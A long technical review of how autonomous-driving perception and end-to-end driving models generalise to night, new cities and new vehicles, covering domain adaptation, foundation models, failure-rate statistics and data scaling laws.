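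MGCDA, from the Dark Zurich team, reduced such mistakes by approaching night in stages. It adapts a daytime network to twilight, uses the adapted network to label real twilight images, and trains the night network on these labelled images together with artificial night images. Adding the twilight images without this order gave a mean IoU of 34.0 on the Dark Zurich test, while the staged version reached 38.2. Correcting the twilight labels with the paired daytime images raised the score to 42.5. Because people and vehicles move, MGCDA gives the daytime image less weight for these classes when the two images differ, so the correction helps more with buildings than with pedestrians.

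### Aligning day and night features

Another approach tries to make the segmentation network's internal features, or its outputs, similar for day and night images. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish day images from night images using these features or outputs. The segmentation network trains on labelled daytime images and is also penalised whenever the discriminator identifies a night image. If this works, the later layers can process night features as if they came from daytime images.

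Day and night features can have similar overall statistics even when their classes are mismatched. For example, the features of a black night sky could end up closer to those of a daytime building than to those of a daytime sky. ADVENT, a 2019 method that aligns outputs, had an IoU of 2.0% for sky on Dark Zurich. Its mean IoU across all classes was 29.7%, barely above the 28.8% of the same network without adaptation.

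### Turning day images into night ones

Developers can also convert labelled daytime images into artificial night images. CycleGAN, which the Dark Zurich team used, trains one network to turn day into night and another to turn night into day, using unpaired photographs. Each network must produce images that a discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones, and an image passed through both must come back close to the original. The round-trip requirement makes CycleGAN more likely to leave people and roads where they were, so that the daytime labels still fit.

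Training a daytime segmentation network on these images raised its mean IoU on Dark Zurich from 28.5 to 40.2, most of the improvement that the full MGCDA method achieved. The score reached only 37.1 when CycleGAN was trained on small crops, probably because crops do not show how light varies across a whole street.

Sakaridis and colleagues also tried the opposite conversion. Turning the night test images into daytime ones lowered the daytime network's score from 28.5 to 7.2. Three methods of improving brightness or contrast also lowered it, to between 17.9 and 23.0. A brightened image may look clearer to a person but still differ from the daytime images the network learned from.

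Results for object detection are mixed. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used a text-guided image editor to create night, fog, rain and snow scenes. Removing images in which the editor had invented content left 4,137 night images from 7,083 originals. The added scenes did not clearly improve YOLO detectors, but they raised the average precision of Faster R-CNN, an older design, for pedestrians at night and in rain by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

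Artificial images may lack real sensor noise, but this matters less in training than in a simulated safety test, because the developer can test the trained model on real night images to see whether the artificial ones helped.

### Starting from a foundation model

A foundation model learns from a large, varied collection of images before it is trained for driving. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) describes two ways to do this without human labels. One hides much of an image and trains the network to reconstruct the missing parts. The other trains the network to produce similar features for differently cropped or coloured versions of the same image, and different features for other images. A network trained to ignore changes in colour may also cope better with changes in light.

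*Rein++* (2025) adapts a foundation model to segmentation without changing its original weights. Small trainable modules calculate a correction Δfᵢ to the features fᵢ from each layer, and the next layer processes fᵢ + Δfᵢ. For Meta's DINOv2 Large, training adjusts about 3 million parameters in these modules instead of the model's own 304 million.

Pretraining seems to matter more than the corrections. After training on Cityscapes, DINOv2 Large with the corrections scored 71.9 on ACDC's validation images from all four conditions, and it scored 71.5 with no corrections and only a newly trained output stage. Retraining all the weights lowered the score to 68.9, probably because the model lost some of what it had learned from more varied images. CLIP, a foundation model trained on captioned images, scored only 56.0 with its weights fixed, so a developer cannot assume that every large pretrained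 model will perform as well.

A developer with a few labelled night images would keep the foundation model fixed and train only the corrections and output stage, first on daytime labels and then on the night labels. Training would stop when performance on a separate set of night images no longer improved. Adjusting fewer parameters makes the network less able to memorise the few streets in the night images. *Rein++* supports the general approach, but its experiments used daytime labels and unlabelled night images.

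In the ACDC experiments, the first 100 labelled images gave DeepLabv2, an older network, about half of the improvement it got from all 1,600. Its score across the four conditions was 38.0 after training on Cityscapes, 47.1 after training on 100 labelled ACDC images, 49.3 with 200 and 55.3 with all 1,600. Night labels may be especially useful, because DeepLabv3+ scored 58.5 in fog after training on 400 night images, but only 40.7 at night after training on 400 fog images.

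### From 28 to over 70 on night images

The table gives mean IoU on each benchmark's night test images. HRNet was trained on 1,600 labelled ACDC images, 400 of them taken at night.

| Method | Main technique | Night labels | Dark Zurich | ACDC night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Daytime training only | 0 | 28.5 | 29.0 |
| ADVENT (2019) | Aligned outputs | 0 | 29.7 | 31.7 |
| MGCDA (2020) | Artificial night images, twilight stage | 0 | 42.5 | 40.8 |
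| HRNet (2021) | Ordinary training on labelled images | 400 | not reported | 65.3 |
| MIC (2023) | Pseudo-labels, with parts of images hidden | 0 | 60.2 | not reported |
| *Rein++*, daytime images only | Foundation model | 0 | not reported | 70.6 |
| *Rein++*, with unlabelled night images | Foundation model and pseudo-labels | 0 | 71.5 | not reported |

By 2025, the foundation model DINOv2, adapted only on daytime images, outperformed a 2021 network trained with 400 labelled night images. This is strong evidence that pretraining can replace many task-specific labels. The approach needs few night labels but still depends on a very large image collection. DINOv2 was pretrained on 142 million images, probably including many taken at night.

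Two later papers report state-of-the-art results without exceeding these scores. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reaches 72.9 on ACDC's test images from all conditions, compared with 78.4 for *Rein++*. The newer method uses older networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about its training technique. It and *Ultra* (2026) both score 52.8 on Dark Zurich's 50 validation images.

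The validation scores are not comparable with the test scores in the table. An earlier method, HRDA, has reported scores of 42.1 on the validation images and 55.9 on the test images. The two sets come from different laps of the same city, so the choice of streets can apparently change a score as much as several years of better methods.

Some methods continue to adapt the network while it is in use. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, reports that one network scored 40.3 on ACDC's night images without adaptation and 44.2 with the best method in the survey's main comparison. Two other methods reduced the score to 38.2 and 37.5. Adapting during use also complicates a safety case, because the network on the road no longer has the weights the developer tested.

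### Finding objects instead of labelling pixels

Braking depends more directly on object detection. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) tested three detectors on real drives in 25 combinations of route, weather and light. YOLOv8 is fast enough to use in a car, Co-DETR is larger, and SAM3 is a foundation model that finds objects from a text prompt such as "pedestrian". SAM3 received no examples from the dataset, so its results are zero-shot. The scores are average precision across eight classes, including people and cars.

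| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus, no light | 37.2 | 38.6 | 51.7 |
| Residential, no light | 23.7 | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| Rural, no light | 28.2 | 29.0 | 53.7 |
| Highway, no light | 12.9 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Mean over all adverse conditions | 34.2 | 53.2 | 56.1 |

SAM3 clearly outperformed the others on three of the four dark routes. On the unlit highway, where motion blur adds to the darkness, it scored only 26.8. Early detection matters most for a truck at highway speed, so even the best zero-shot result here would be inadequate without other sensors.

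SAM3 is too slow to run in a car, so the team used it to label other images from the drives and trained YOLOv8 on those labels. YOLOv8's mean score rose from 34.2 to 50.2 without any hand-labelled training images. This is a useful way to transfer a large model's ability to a small one, but the measured gain is probably too high. The training and test images came from the same drives and a pool sampled twice a second, so some test images may have had near-duplicates in training.

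Few-shot detection, which uses a handful of labelled examples, has a weaker record. *FSDAM* (Hamid, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites average precision of 15 to 30% for detectors with 10 to 30 examples, though not specifically at night or in bad weather. It also describes few-shot learning as underexplored in autonomous driving. With only 90 examples, its own model roughly matched models trained on a full dataset at predicting where drivers look, but predicting a rough map of attention is easier than locating every pedestrian.

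### Pedestrians hidden in the average

A network can have a high mean IoU and still miss many pedestrians. Suppose one nearby person covers 10,000 pixels and ten distant people cover 100 pixels each. A network that labels the nearby person perfectly and misses the other ten has an IoU for people of 10,000/11,000, or 91%.

The average over classes can also hide a decline in how well a network labels people. When DeepLabv2 trained on 100 labelled ACDC images instead of Cityscapes, its mean score rose by 9.1 points, but its score fell from 43.1 to 42.5 for people and from 22.1 to 16.5 for riders. Road, pavement, building and sky accounted for almost two-thirds of the improvement in the mean.

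The 2026 self-paced learning method is a similar example. On ACDC's validation images it scores 72.7 overall, just above the 72.4 of an earlier method called CoDA, but for people it scores 66.5 and CoDA scores 71.3. CoDA would be the better choice if pedestrians mattered most, although the score for people does not show how many of them the network missed.

### A few hundred images and a low miss rate

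In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. Average precision at night was up to 62.9% lower than on clear BDD100K images. Some of this decline may come from the change from American to Swiss streets, or from a different camera.

The night test set contains 829 people in 487 images. Even if a detector found all of them, the zero-failure rule would only show that its miss rate was below about one in 276. For a subset of 40 people in dark clothes beyond 50 metres, the bound would be about 7%. People in the same image are also not independent samples, because they share its lighting and background, although ACDC's designers chose images at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.

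### Choosing a winner by its test score

When researchers choose the method with the highest test score, that score overstates how well the method will do on new images. Suppose 20 detectors all miss 5% of pedestrians, and a developer tests them on the same 829 people. Each measured miss rate has a standard error of about 0.76 percentage points. If the detectors' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will appear to miss only about 3.6% on average, but it would still miss 5% on new images. The effect is smaller when the detectors tend to miss the same people.

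Small differences on a benchmark therefore deserve caution. In the self-paced learning paper's ACDC comparison, its method scores 72.9 points and the next-best method scores 72.7, with no margin of error reported. ACDC withholds its test labels, so researchers cannot train on them, but they can still submit predictions from many versions of a method and compare the scores.

A developer can avoid this problem by using validation images to choose a method and then running the chosen method once on the test images. Since adaptation now needs few night labels for training, most of the labels can go to testing. With 600 labelled night images, for example, a developer might train on 50, choose a method on another 50 and keep 500 for the final test. If the method had no failures on those 500, its failure rate per image would be below 0.6% by the zero-failure rule.

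## A driving model trained by day and tested at night

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into steering and speed, without first producing a list of objects for other software to act on. A score for labelling pixels therefore gives little idea of how well such a model drives at night. Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) tested the driving itself in *See Less, Drive Better*. They trained a small control network only on rural roads in summer, in dry daylight, then tested its driving zero-shot in other seasons, in rain and snow, in towns and at night.

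### Frozen features and random patches

BLIP-2, a foundation model trained on captioned images, divides each camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, called its features. The control network receives these features instead of the image. Mallak and colleagues kept BLIP-2's weights fixed while training the control network to turn the features into steering and throttle by imitating a simulated controller that had access to the true state of the scene.

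BLIP-2 mixes information between patches through self-attention. For each patch, it scores every other patch, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what the patches contain. An earlier system, Drive Anywhere, makes each feature more local by adding a negative number to the scores of distant patches, which shrinks their weights. But earlier layers have already done some mixing, so the features still overlap heavily. Across 10,000 images, 17 of 64 principal components (independent directions in which the features vary) accounted for 90% of the variation.

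This overlap may encourage the network to rely on accidental cues. On sunny roads, for example, a bright verge might happen to mark the edge of the lane, and many patches would carry traces of it. The team's method, Stochastic Patch Selection (SPS), keeps a random half of the patches in each image and replaces the rest with zeros. The selection changes with every image. A network that depended on a few particular patches would often fail in training, so it has to learn from cues that remain whichever patches are kept.

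SPS also saves computing time because the software can skip the discarded patches. Mallak and colleagues report a speed-up of 2.4 times, but they appear to have added the percentage gains of separate components. The components' total time falls from 2.19 to 1.13 seconds, a speed-up of 1.9 times.

SPS keeps selecting patches at random while the car is driving, which could be a problem for small objects. If a distant pedestrian fills one patch, SPS discards that patch in half of the images, and the chance that it does so in five consecutive images is about 1 in 32. Neighbouring patches may still carry some trace of the person. Mallak and colleagues prove that a random selection preserves the main content of a scene, but their proof requires more patches when one patch holds information that the others lack, as could happen with a lone pedestrian. The tests used cars and animals as obstacles,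 not people, so they don't show how well SPS handles pedestrians.

### The night scores

Each score is an average over 100 simulated drives of about 20 seconds. It measures how much of the drive the car completed before it crossed a lane boundary, hit or came dangerously close to something, or turned more than 30 degrees away from the lane's direction. A score of 1 means no failures. The columns show the surroundings and the type of obstacle.

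| Method | Source of the features | Rural, car | Rural, animal | Urban, car | Urban, animal | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-FM | No foundation model | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MF | Foundation models that cut the image into regions and describe each one | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| I-ViT | Inner layers of an image-only foundation model | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
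| Drive Anywhere | BLIP-2, all patches | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SPS | BLIP-2, random half of the patches | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Most of the improvement comes from the pretrained features. Drive Anywhere scored 0.46 higher than the network without a foundation model, and random selection added another 0.05. On rural roads, SPS led Drive Anywhere by 0.03 and 0.01, differences that could easily be chance with 100 drives per condition. The team also tested nine versions of its method on the same conditions and featured the one with the best average, which probably overstates its performance slightly.

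MF uses a foundation model but did no better at night than the network without one, so using a foundation model was not enough on its own. MF also scored 0.72 in the daytime conditions it had trained on, where all the other methods scored 1.00.

Darkness was not the hardest change for SPS. It scored 0.82 in town by day and 0.87 at night with cars as obstacles, and 0.79 and 0.88 with animals. Darkness probably didn't make driving easier, so the night drives may have used simpler streets. A test of darkness alone would use the same streets, with the same obstacles in the same places, by day and by night.

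Even the best scores are far from what a car would need on the road. If failures occur at a steady rate, a score of 0.88 over 20 seconds means about one failure every 80 seconds.

All these scores come from VISTA, a simulator built from about two hours of real driving in varied light and weather. Mallak and colleagues also put SPS in a real car, a Lexus, without further training. The car followed a rural road in a public park in daylight, then drove through a dim underground garage and avoided cones and boxes. The team's protocol was to count the safety driver's interventions, but they report no count. The car did not drive on an open road at night.

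### Measured moves to new cities

Researchers have measured zero-shot transfer between cities more often than transfer from day to night. A common test is to train a model in Boston and try it in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) measured how far planned paths were from the ones human drivers took. With a conventional pretrained image network, the average error rose from 0.60 metres in Boston to 5.86 in Singapore. With a network trained on unlabelled driving images to predict the features of hidden parts, it rose only from 0.79 to 0.95 metres.

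The second result is impressive but needs two qualifications. The pretraining images came from nuScenes, which covers only Boston and Singapore. If the team used images from both cities, the network had already been trained on images of Singapore's streets, though not on how people drove there. The advantage also disappeared when the driving data used for training came from Singapore instead of Boston. The same design then had an error of 2.50 metres in Singapore and 3.50 in Boston, compared with 0.87 and 1.11 for the conventional network.

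The loss also depends on the driving model. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a different Boston-trained model had an error of 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Adapting the model during use reduced the Singapore errors to between 0.90 and 1.25 metres.

Results for switching to the left side of the road are just as mixed. In one simulated example from *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), two cars using a Boston-trained policy drift to the right in Singapore and collide head-on after 3.3 seconds. But in *TerraZero* (2026), a policy trained only on US maps scored 0.747 for realism in simulated Singapore, against 0.748 for one whose training included Singapore. *TerraZero* attributes this result to rewarding progress along whatever road the car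 is on and to varying how the simulated vehicles move. Both experiments mainly test driving decisions rather than perception.

A test scene can also be less new than it seems. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard driving benchmark, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Scores on the same scenes fell by 3.4 to 6.1 points out of 100 when they retrained three sensor-based models without data from the test locations. When they left out all of Pittsburgh, two of the models lost about 11 points there. A day-to-night test could have the same flaw if its night scenes are on roads the model saw in daytime training.

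### What companies report

Companies report much smoother transfers but give less evidence for them. Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving software, has published the most figures, which appear in EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. The table also includes Helm.ai and Waabi. Helm.ai is a US software company whose press release, *Helm.ai breaks the data wall* (2025), describes a drive in Torrance, California. Waabi moved its software to a new Volvo truck.

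| Company and move | New local or vehicle data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve, UK to US | None | Performance "lagged initially" |
| Wayve, UK to US | 100 hours | 5 times better |
| Wayve, UK to US | 500 hours | 40 times better |
| Wayve, UK and US to Germany | None | 3 times better than its first US attempt |
| Wayve, to a new type of vehicle | 100 hours | 8 times better |
| Helm.ai, to Torrance | None | 20 minutes without a steering disengagement |
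| Waabi, to a new truck | None | Worked without new data |

Wayve's 40-fold improvement in the US does not give a failure rate unless the starting rate is known. If the car needed help once a mile on arrival, it would have needed help once every 40 miles after the improvement. Accounts of its final performance also differ, with EV Magazine describing parity with the UK after 500 hours and Autonomous Vehicle International describing performance "approaching" the UK level. Helm.ai's 20 minutes are consistent with a true rate of one steering disengagement every 7 minutes.

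Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities (about 13) and only sparse data, from carmakers or other fleets, for another 47%. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours with human supervisors, but the post does not give the number of interventions.

Even a record of no injury crashes over those hours would not show that the model has as few injury crashes as human drivers. The 95% upper bound on its injury crash rate would be one per 3,300 hours, about three times the human benchmark that Waymo uses (about one per 10,600 hours at 25 mph). Wayve's supervisors may also have prevented crashes.

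### Whether pretraining makes large datasets unnecessary

Helm.ai uses results like these to argue against collecting ever more driving data. Its article *Factored Embodied AI* compares a driving model to a 16-year-old, who can learn to drive in weeks because years of seeing have already taught them about solid objects and distance. Helm.ai trains perception separately, and says its planner needed only simulation and 1,000 hours of real driving. *See Less, Drive Better* provides the best measured evidence for this argument, since SPS drove at night without being trained on any night driving data. If the approach works more widely, developers could add a new region or condition without first recording thousands of hours of driving in it.

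But the 16-year-old has 16 years of visual experience, and Helm.ai's perception software learned from what the company calls internet-scale video. BLIP-2's very large pretraining collection, like DINOv2's, probably includes many night scenes, although Mallak and colleagues do not report how many. Night scenes may therefore have been new to the control network but not to BLIP-2. Researchers could test this by pretraining a similar model without night images and repeating the experiment. Until then, it is more accurate to say that pretraining has shifted much of the need for data from driving recordings to general images.

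This is still a saving, because a developer can reuse a model that someone else has pretrained. Large driving datasets may also remain useful for reliability. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, an early Wayve model learned to drive round the block and respond to traffic lights from less than 40 hours of driving. Wayve now trains on tens of petabytes, and its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says reliability requires that scale. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, attributes the company's zero-shot driving in more than 500 cities to training data from over 70 countries. If so, broad driving data partly explains why Wayve needs little local data.

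General images also lack some of what a car needs. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which adapts a vision-language model to driving, argues that pretraining matters because no finite driving dataset can cover every rare situation. But performance was limited when its developers froze the pretrained model and trained only a new component for locating objects in 3D. They then trained the whole perception system on driving data. Web photographs seldom come with lidar measurements, and people tend to publish night pictures that came out well, so grainy images of dark roads may be scarce.

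Pretraining also complicates the safety case. A developer who did not assemble the pretraining data may be unable to provide the traceability expected under ISO/PAS 8800, or to rule out that the data includes images from a public night benchmark. Testing on private recordings made after the foundation model's release would avoid this overlap.

### Few examples to learn, many trials to prove

A pretrained model may need only ten examples to learn a new condition, but the zero-failure bound does not depend on pretraining or on the number of night images in the training data. After ten night encounters without a failure, a failure rate of up to 26% is still plausible.

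Few-shot learning can even increase the amount of testing required, because each adapted model may need to be tested separately. If a developer adapted a model separately to 20 cities and had to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each, it would need about 3,000 failure-free encounters per city, or 60,000 in all.

Prior evidence could reduce these numbers. Suppose a developer has shown that a system almost never fails by day, and initially gives a probability q that it is equally safe at night. If it is not, it fails in a share r of night encounters. After n night encounters without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the probability that night is worse:

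(1 − q)(1 − r)^n / [q + (1 − q)(1 − r)^n]

The table shows how many failure-free encounters bring this probability down to 5%.

| Initial probability that night is as safe as day (q) | If it otherwise fails 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 512 | 5,140 |
| 50% | 28 | 293 | 2,943 |
| 90% | 8 | 75 | 747 |

Raising the initial probability from 10% to 90% cuts the number of encounters needed by a factor of six or seven, but that number still grows about tenfold each time the possible failure becomes ten times rarer. With good prior evidence, a handful of encounters can rule out a frequent failure at night, but ruling out a rare one still takes hundreds or thousands.

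The developer also has to justify q, and can do so partly with evidence of how often the system has coped with earlier new conditions. If Wayve's cars had driven acceptably in all 13 or so cities for which the company had no data, and those cities were a fair sample, the share of new cities with serious problems could still be as high as 21%. That would support a q of about 80% for the next similar city, but not for the first night in a city where the cars had driven only by day. The IIHS tests at different light levels showed that intuition is a poor guide to which conditions are similar.

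A physical explanation is better support for applying daytime results at night. Darkness does not weaken a lidar's return signal, so daytime trials of a lidar detector should be evidence for much of its performance at night, provided that people at night wear similar clothes and behave similarly. The same reasoning does not apply to a camera, because it receives less light at night.

With an end-to-end model, it is harder to explain why two conditions should be equivalent. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software, but Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that it is difficult to see how the software makes decisions (Shirouzu, *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*). Waymo told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale", and it combines them with maps and hand-written rules.

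Developers can also get more information from each trial by measuring the margin instead of recording only success or failure. Suppose a car must detect pedestrians at least 50 metres away, and in 50 night encounters it detects them at an average of 90 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The average is four standard deviations above the limit. If the distances follow a bell curve, the 95% upper bound on the rate of late detections is about 1 in 2,000. Recording only that all 50 detections were in time gives a bound of 6%.

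But 50 encounters cannot show that the bell curve holds so far from the average. If one pedestrian in 100 wears clothing that the system detects much later, there is a 61% chance that the 50 encounters include no such pedestrian. The developer would then calculate a very low failure rate without having tested the system on the people most at risk.

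## Measured scaling laws: how much driving data is needed

Helm.ai argues that pretraining can replace much of the driving data a developer would otherwise collect, while Wayve says reliability requires huge amounts of data. Scaling laws help test such claims. To find a scaling law, researchers train the same kind of model on datasets of increasing size, measure its error each time and fit a curve to the results.

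### How a power law works

Most of these curves are power laws:

error = a × n^(−b)

Here n is the amount of data, a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how fast the error falls. Multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by k^(−b), so halving the error requires k = 2^(1/b). If b is 0.25, k is 2^4, or 16. A developer with 1,000 hours of driving would then need 16,000 hours to halve the error and 256,000 to halve it again.

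Many measured curves also flatten towards a floor c, so that error = c + a × n^(−b). Adding data of the same kind does not lower this floor, which may reflect behaviour that nobody could predict or a model too small to learn more.

### Four studies of driving data

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used ONE-Drive, a dataset the researchers built with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used NVIDIA's internal recordings, and *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used Waymo's. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on Waymo's public data and examined what the models had learned.

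All four tested their models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model plans or predicts movement in a recorded scene, and researchers compare its output with what happened. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so an early mistake changes the situation it faces next.

| Study | Training data | Model's input | Open-loop error | Fitted curve | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
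| Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations (30,000 hours) | Camera images and lidar | Average distance from the human driver's path over 6 seconds | 0.683 × n^(−0.188) | Safety and comfort improve more slowly from 200,000–700,000 demonstrations |
| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | Images, mainly from one camera | Distance from the human driver's position after 3 seconds | 0.543 + 1.358 × n^(−0.396) | No improvement beyond 256 hours |
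| Baniodeh and colleagues | Up to 447,000 hours | Road users' positions, road layout, traffic lights | Loss when predicting 11 seconds of movement | Power law plus a constant, as a function of computation | Failures keep falling |
| Jeon and colleagues | 100 to 80,000 nine-second scenes (200 hours) | Vehicles' states and road layout | Loss when imitating human drivers | Power law that levels off | Little improvement beyond 10,000–20,000 scenes |

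The two numerical curves use errors on different relative scales, so their heights are not comparable.

### Errors on recorded drives

The ONE-Drive study found a scaling exponent b of 0.188, which means that doubling the data lowers the error by 12% and halving the error takes 40 times as much data. The fit is close, but it is based on only five models.

NVIDIA's curve has a larger b, but its floor matters more. At 8,192 hours, the curve gives an error of 0.581, of which 0.543 is the floor. Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing the error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, reducing it by 3% about 29,000 more, and reducing it by 5% about 273,000 more. On this curve, even unlimited data could not reduce the error by more than about 7%.

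Part of that floor comes from the model's size. A version with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. A developer whose curve has flattened should therefore try a larger model before sending out more cars to collect data.

The NVIDIA team also tested how well such curves predict. They fitted them to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, then estimated how much data the model would need to reach the error they had measured at 8,192 hours. The estimates were too low for all driving (4,793 hours) and for turns (2,789 hours), and too high for lane changes (10,000 hours). These predictions went only four times beyond the fitted data, so forecasts of what a fleet will achieve with a hundred times more data deserve little confidence.

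Waymo's study used far more data, but it does not isolate the effect of data because Baniodeh and colleagues increased model size, data and computation together. With ten times the computation, the best combination was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computation, their best models were about 50 times smaller than language models and needed much more data. One possible reason they give is that most of the recorded driving is uneventful, such as going straight.

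### Driving in simulation

In NVIDIA's closed-loop test, the car followed a highway with little traffic. The average distance it drove before leaving the drivable area levelled off at about 1 kilometre with 256 hours of data. Using 32 times more data brought no further gain, although the open-loop error kept falling. In the ONE-Drive study, navigation and efficiency scores rose steadily with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed.

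One explanation is that recordings of good driving seldom show a car drifting out of its lane. A model trained to imitate them can make a small error that leads to a situation it has not learned to correct, and more recordings add few examples of such situations. Differences between real and simulated images may also contribute.

Waymo's models avoid the second problem because they receive positions instead of images. That may help explain why closed-loop failures kept falling as the models grew. But the study counted a simulated drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the measure still partly rewards imitation.

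Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a power law for driving performance. Waymo's blog post *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that developers can begin to "know with certainty" that larger and better datasets and models will improve performance. The study shows only a trend over the range it tested.

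Jeon and colleagues found that the training method can matter more than the amount of data. Their imitation model hit another vehicle in 18.3% of unseen scenes after training on 100 scenes, in 7.3% after 5,000, and still in 7.3% after 80,000. A model of similar size that learned by trial and error in simulation collided in 2.3% of unseen scenes after training on 10,000 scenes.

The team then trained simple classifiers to predict, from the models' internal activations, where nearby vehicles were about to go. More data helped the models ignore distant vehicles. Before collisions, however, the signal for the dangerous vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash.

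### Random and targeted collection

Suppose a condition, such as fog at night, makes up 1% of driving, and a developer has recorded 10,000 hours at random. About 100 of those hours show the condition. If the error in that condition depends only on the hours that show it, and follows a power law with exponent b = 0.25, halving the error takes 1,600 such hours, or 1,500 more. Collecting them through random driving would take another 150,000 hours. Targeted collection is cheaper as long as each hour it records of the condition costs less than 100 hours of random driving.

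That is the most favourable case for targeting, because the model probably learns something about the condition from ordinary driving too. The table shows how targeting's advantage shrinks as ordinary hours become more useful.

| Value of an ordinary hour, relative to an hour in the condition | Extra hours, targeted | Extra hours, random | Advantage of targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 150,000 | 100 times |
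| 1% | 3,000 | 150,000 | 50 times |
| 10% | 16,350 | 150,000 | 9 times |
| 50% | 75,750 | 150,000 | 2 times |

None of the four studies measured this value for day and night. Waymo's study measured a different kind of transfer. For learning how Waymo's own car should drive, ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers.

### What a few thousand added examples achieved

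Zheng and colleagues directly tested the effect of targeted data. They sorted their recordings into 23 scenario types, chose two on which the model performed badly, and added examples of those two while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations.

| Scenario | Examples | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes to exit onto a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
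| Joining the main highway from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

The paper describes the first increase in examples as a doubling, but it was 45% for the first scenario and 131% for the second. Errors fell by about 10% and 17%, respectively. With roughly four times the original examples, they fell by 33% and 25%. The paper gives 22.8% for the second scenario, which does not match its own error figures.

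The largest increase added 16,864 examples of the first scenario, or about 126 hours at the dataset's average demonstration length of 27 seconds. These exits made up 0.25% of the original 2 million demonstrations. At that rate, collecting as many at random would have taken about 6.8 million more demonstrations, or 51,000 hours, which is more than all of ONE-Drive.

This is good evidence that the mix of data matters. Zheng and colleagues conclude that targeted additions are more efficient than enlarging the whole dataset, but they report no matching run in which they enlarged the whole dataset and measured these two scenarios, so the size of the advantage is an inference. They also chose scenarios with plenty of room for improvement and measured only open-loop error.

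### Combining familiar elements

A developer would need fewer targeted recordings if models could combine what they had learned separately. To test whether they can, Zheng and colleagues removed two scenario types from training: steering around an obstacle at highway speed, and waiting to turn. The remaining 21 types included highway driving, steering around obstacles at low speed, turning, and queuing at red lights.

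After training on 50,000 demonstrations, the model made larger errors in the two scenarios absent from its training data than in similar ones it had seen. The gap narrowed quickly as the training set grew to 700,000 and then 2 million demonstrations. The model eventually did better in one of the absent scenarios, avoiding obstacles on the highway, than in some scenarios in its training data.

The result suggests that a model trained on a large, varied dataset can handle some situations the dataset does not contain. But two scenarios are a small sample, and some scenario types are easier than others. A stronger test would compare the model's error with that of an identical model trained on the missing scenarios, but the paper makes that comparison only with example images.

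It is also unclear whether perception can combine familiar elements as easily as planning can. A model may have learned to drive fast and to steer around an obstacle, and a path that does both resembles paths in its training data. In perception, darkness and clothing can together have effects that neither has alone, as in the IIHS tests with reflective strips.

### Choosing clips from a large pool

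A company with more recordings than it can label or train on has to choose among them. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, used scaling curves to do this. Their method, MOSAIC, divides the pool into clusters, such as cities, and trains on small samples from each. It then fits a curve to the expected gain from adding n clips from a cluster:

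gain = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here a is the most the cluster can contribute, and τ sets how quickly its contribution levels off. MOSAIC repeatedly takes the next clip from the cluster with the largest predicted gain. In one experiment, it began with Boston and Singapore, moved to Pittsburgh as the curves for those two cities flattened, and added Las Vegas last.

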